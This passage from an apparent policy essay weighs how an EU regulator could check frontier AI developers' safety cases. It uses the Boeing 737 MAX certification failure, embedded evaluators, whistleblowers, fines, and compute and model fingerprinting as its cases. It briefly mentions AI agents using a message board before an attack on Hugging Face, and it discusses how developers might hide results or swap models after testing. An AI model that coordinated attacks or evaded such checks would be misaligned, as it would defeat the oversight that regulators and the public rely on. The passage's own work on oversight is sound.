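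Finally, the office needs a standard for deciding whether the evidence is good enough, which more staff would not provide. Without one, an inspector could confirm both Anthropic's and the British institute's very different results for Mythos 5.1 and still not know whether to approve the model. A developer refused approval could also go to court, where the Commission would have to defend a judgement it had not explained in advance.

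The lack of a standard is also a problem for the current rules, but a smaller one. Even without a general definition of safety, the Commission can already punish a company that breaks its own written criteria, hides an incident or skips an evaluation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators in other industries don't repeat a manufacturer's work. They read its argument, look for weak points and ask for more evidence where they need it. This gives supporters of safety cases a good reply to the complaint that regulators lack the resources to repeat an AI developer's work. The Boeing 737 MAX is a test of this reply, because Boeing did much of the certification work on its own aircraft.

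US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had a few dozen. The US transportation department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The aircraft's new features included MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In the early design, MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees, but key FAA engineers later told investigators that they had not known about the change. The software acted on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air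 flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

Boeing assumed in its safety argument that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing had not given this result to the FAA.

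An auditor who read only Boeing's documents could have found the argument reasonable, because the mistakes were in the facts it relied on. One was out of date, and another was contradicted by a result that the FAA never saw. A few hours in a simulator could have shown that the assumption about pilots was wrong, while a closer reading of the argument might not have. A regulator therefore has to identify the assumptions on which the conclusion depends and test those itself, though it doesn't have to repeat all of the work. It also needs to see the unfavourable results and be told promptly of any change.

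For an AI model, one such assumption might be that nobody can get dangerous help from it despite its safeguards. The AI Office could have its own experts examine that assumption for a month and rely on the developer's documents for most of the rest. It would also have to make sure that the developer did not change the model after the review, since developers change their models far more often than Boeing redesigns an aircraft.

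Delegation can work. Flying became very safe while manufacturers did much of their own certification. But the FAA had decades of experience, detailed written standards and engineers who understood how aircraft work, and it still missed the flaws in MCAS. The AI Office has none of these advantages to the same degree.

The EU's aviation regulator had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. After the crashes, it did its own review, including test flights, before letting the aircraft fly in Europe again in January 2021. This is a reason not to assume that Europe could save effort by accepting another government's approval of an AI model, because such cooperation works only if somebody has done the checking.

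### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have recently given outside evaluators much closer access to their models than usual. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of the nonprofit METR would have access like that of its own employees. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these arrangements with other ways of checking a developer's claims.

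| Check | Who pays | Who can redact | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluators under the Code | The developer or the evaluator's donors | Terms before release depend on the agreement with the developer | Whatever the access and the time did not allow |
| METR staff at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, narrowly; it cannot veto a report | Redacted passages, and work that six people have no time to examine |
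| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | METR's donors for METR; the others may charge | OpenAI, for confidential information; it can also ask for delays | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Whistleblowers | Nobody, but the employee risks a career | Nobody, though the regulator may keep a report secret | Dangers that staff did not notice or understand |
| Fines for false answers | The EU pays for the investigation | The Commission, when it publishes a decision | Honest mistakes, and questions nobody asked |
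| Technical checks on compute and tests | Developers and regulators | The developer, unless the law requires disclosure | Chips and tests outside the checking system |

METR relies on donations and has had a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free use of their models. This policy is a useful safeguard because an evaluator that needs the next contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator should know about any fee OpenAI pays an assessor, even though a fee would not make the findings worthless. It should also ask about other ties to the industry. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's closest competitor, Anthropic, invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors.

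Having assessors work inside the company addresses the main weakness that the Boeing case exposed, because assessors who can read internal messages and watch tests as they happen may find results the company would have left out. An assessor with wide access might have asked about the agents' message board at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI's own staff had seen the board and missed its importance.

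Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but the comparison overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank cannot remove them. METR can publish a critical report, but it cannot stop a release. Anthropic also chose to give METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators.

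The EU could build on these arrangements without new legislation. Developers that follow the Code must already include any available reports from external evaluators in the Model Report, and the Commission could ask for the passages that a company removed from the public version. Under a stricter law, the AI Office could choose the assessors and pay them from a levy on developers, so that no assessor would depend on a developer's goodwill for its next job.

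Another weakness is that outside checking is concentrated in one group, METR, which now works inside both companies and also took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. If its methods miss a problem, other groups may not have enough access to notice. A regulator that relied on METR for most of its evidence would need other groups to examine the same models in different ways.

### Whistleblowers and fines

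An employee who knows that a safety report is misleading can save a regulator months of work. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for companies that build on general-purpose models. The whistleblower channel costs little and can provide evidence that no outside tester would think to request.

Most people who could report serious risks to EU regulators work in California. The state's SB 53 protects certain employees who report such risks to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people with authority inside the company, but it does not list foreign regulators. An employee in California who reported to the EU might therefore have less protection than one who reported to the attorney general. An agreement between the EU and California to pass on such reports could close part of this gap.

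Whistleblowers are also of little use when nobody inside has noticed the problem, as at Anthropic before it searched its records for break-ins.

The Commission can fine a company as heavily for false or misleading answers to a formal request as for a breach of its main duties. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for such answers, but Article 101 sets no separate maximum for them.

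Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion is deciding whether to hide a bad test result. At 3% of turnover, the largest possible fine is €1.2 billion. If the company expects a 10% chance of getting caught, the average cost of hiding the result is at most €120 million, or a little more than one day's revenue. Delaying an important model by a month could easily cost more. If embedded assessors and whistleblowers raised the chance of getting caught to 50%, the average cost could reach €600 million, which would be a much stronger deterrent. Lawmakers who want honest reports may therefore gain more from improving detection than from raising the maximum fine.

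Executives might fear personal penalties more than fines on the company. A law could require a named executive to sign the safety case and make it an offence to sign one knowing it is false. Neither kind of penalty would do much to prevent sincere overconfidence, and there was a good deal of that in 2026. For example, Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed an incident, and a company that reported that result in good faith would have given the regulator a wrong answer.

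### Checking compute and test results by technical means

Regulators can check some claims more mechanically. They can estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Suppose a developer used 20,000 chips for 75 days, each capable of a thousand trillion operations a second but running at 40% of capacity. The total is about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30% of capacity, it would still be 3.9 × 10^25, so the developer could not plausibly declare a figure below the threshold. Electricity records would show whether the chips were running at all.

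These records can't show what the chips were doing, so a company could claim that it was serving customers and not training a model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model in their memory, and that the developer keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints from a random sample of chips with the record, and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the record was genuine.

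Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips. If an undeclared training run had used 5% of a company's chips, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But nobody runs such a system for frontier models today, and the developer would first have to disclose all its data centres. The chips would also need software or hardware that the developer could not tamper with.

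Fingerprints could also link test results to the model on sale. An evaluator would record the fingerprint of the model it tested, and the AI Office would compare it with that of the version being sold. Changing even one parameter would change the fingerprint, so a developer could not secretly substitute another version. The check would also have to cover filters, instructions and tools, because changing these can make a model much more dangerous even if its parameters stay the same. It would also flag many harmless changes, since companies often adjust their models to run faster, and somebody would have to decide which changes required new tests.

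Selective reporting needs a different remedy, and medicine has an inexpensive one. Researchers register a clinical trial before it starts, so others can notice if the results never appear. AI developers could likewise register their main safety tests with the AI Office before running them, then report every result, including those from failed and abandoned runs. They would still need freedom to explore, because testers often find the most worrying behaviour through unplanned tests. The office could allow this by asking for a complete list of the exploratory runs afterwards, with records that the computers created and signed during the runs. An assessor inside the company could then pick a few runs from the list and ask to see them in full.
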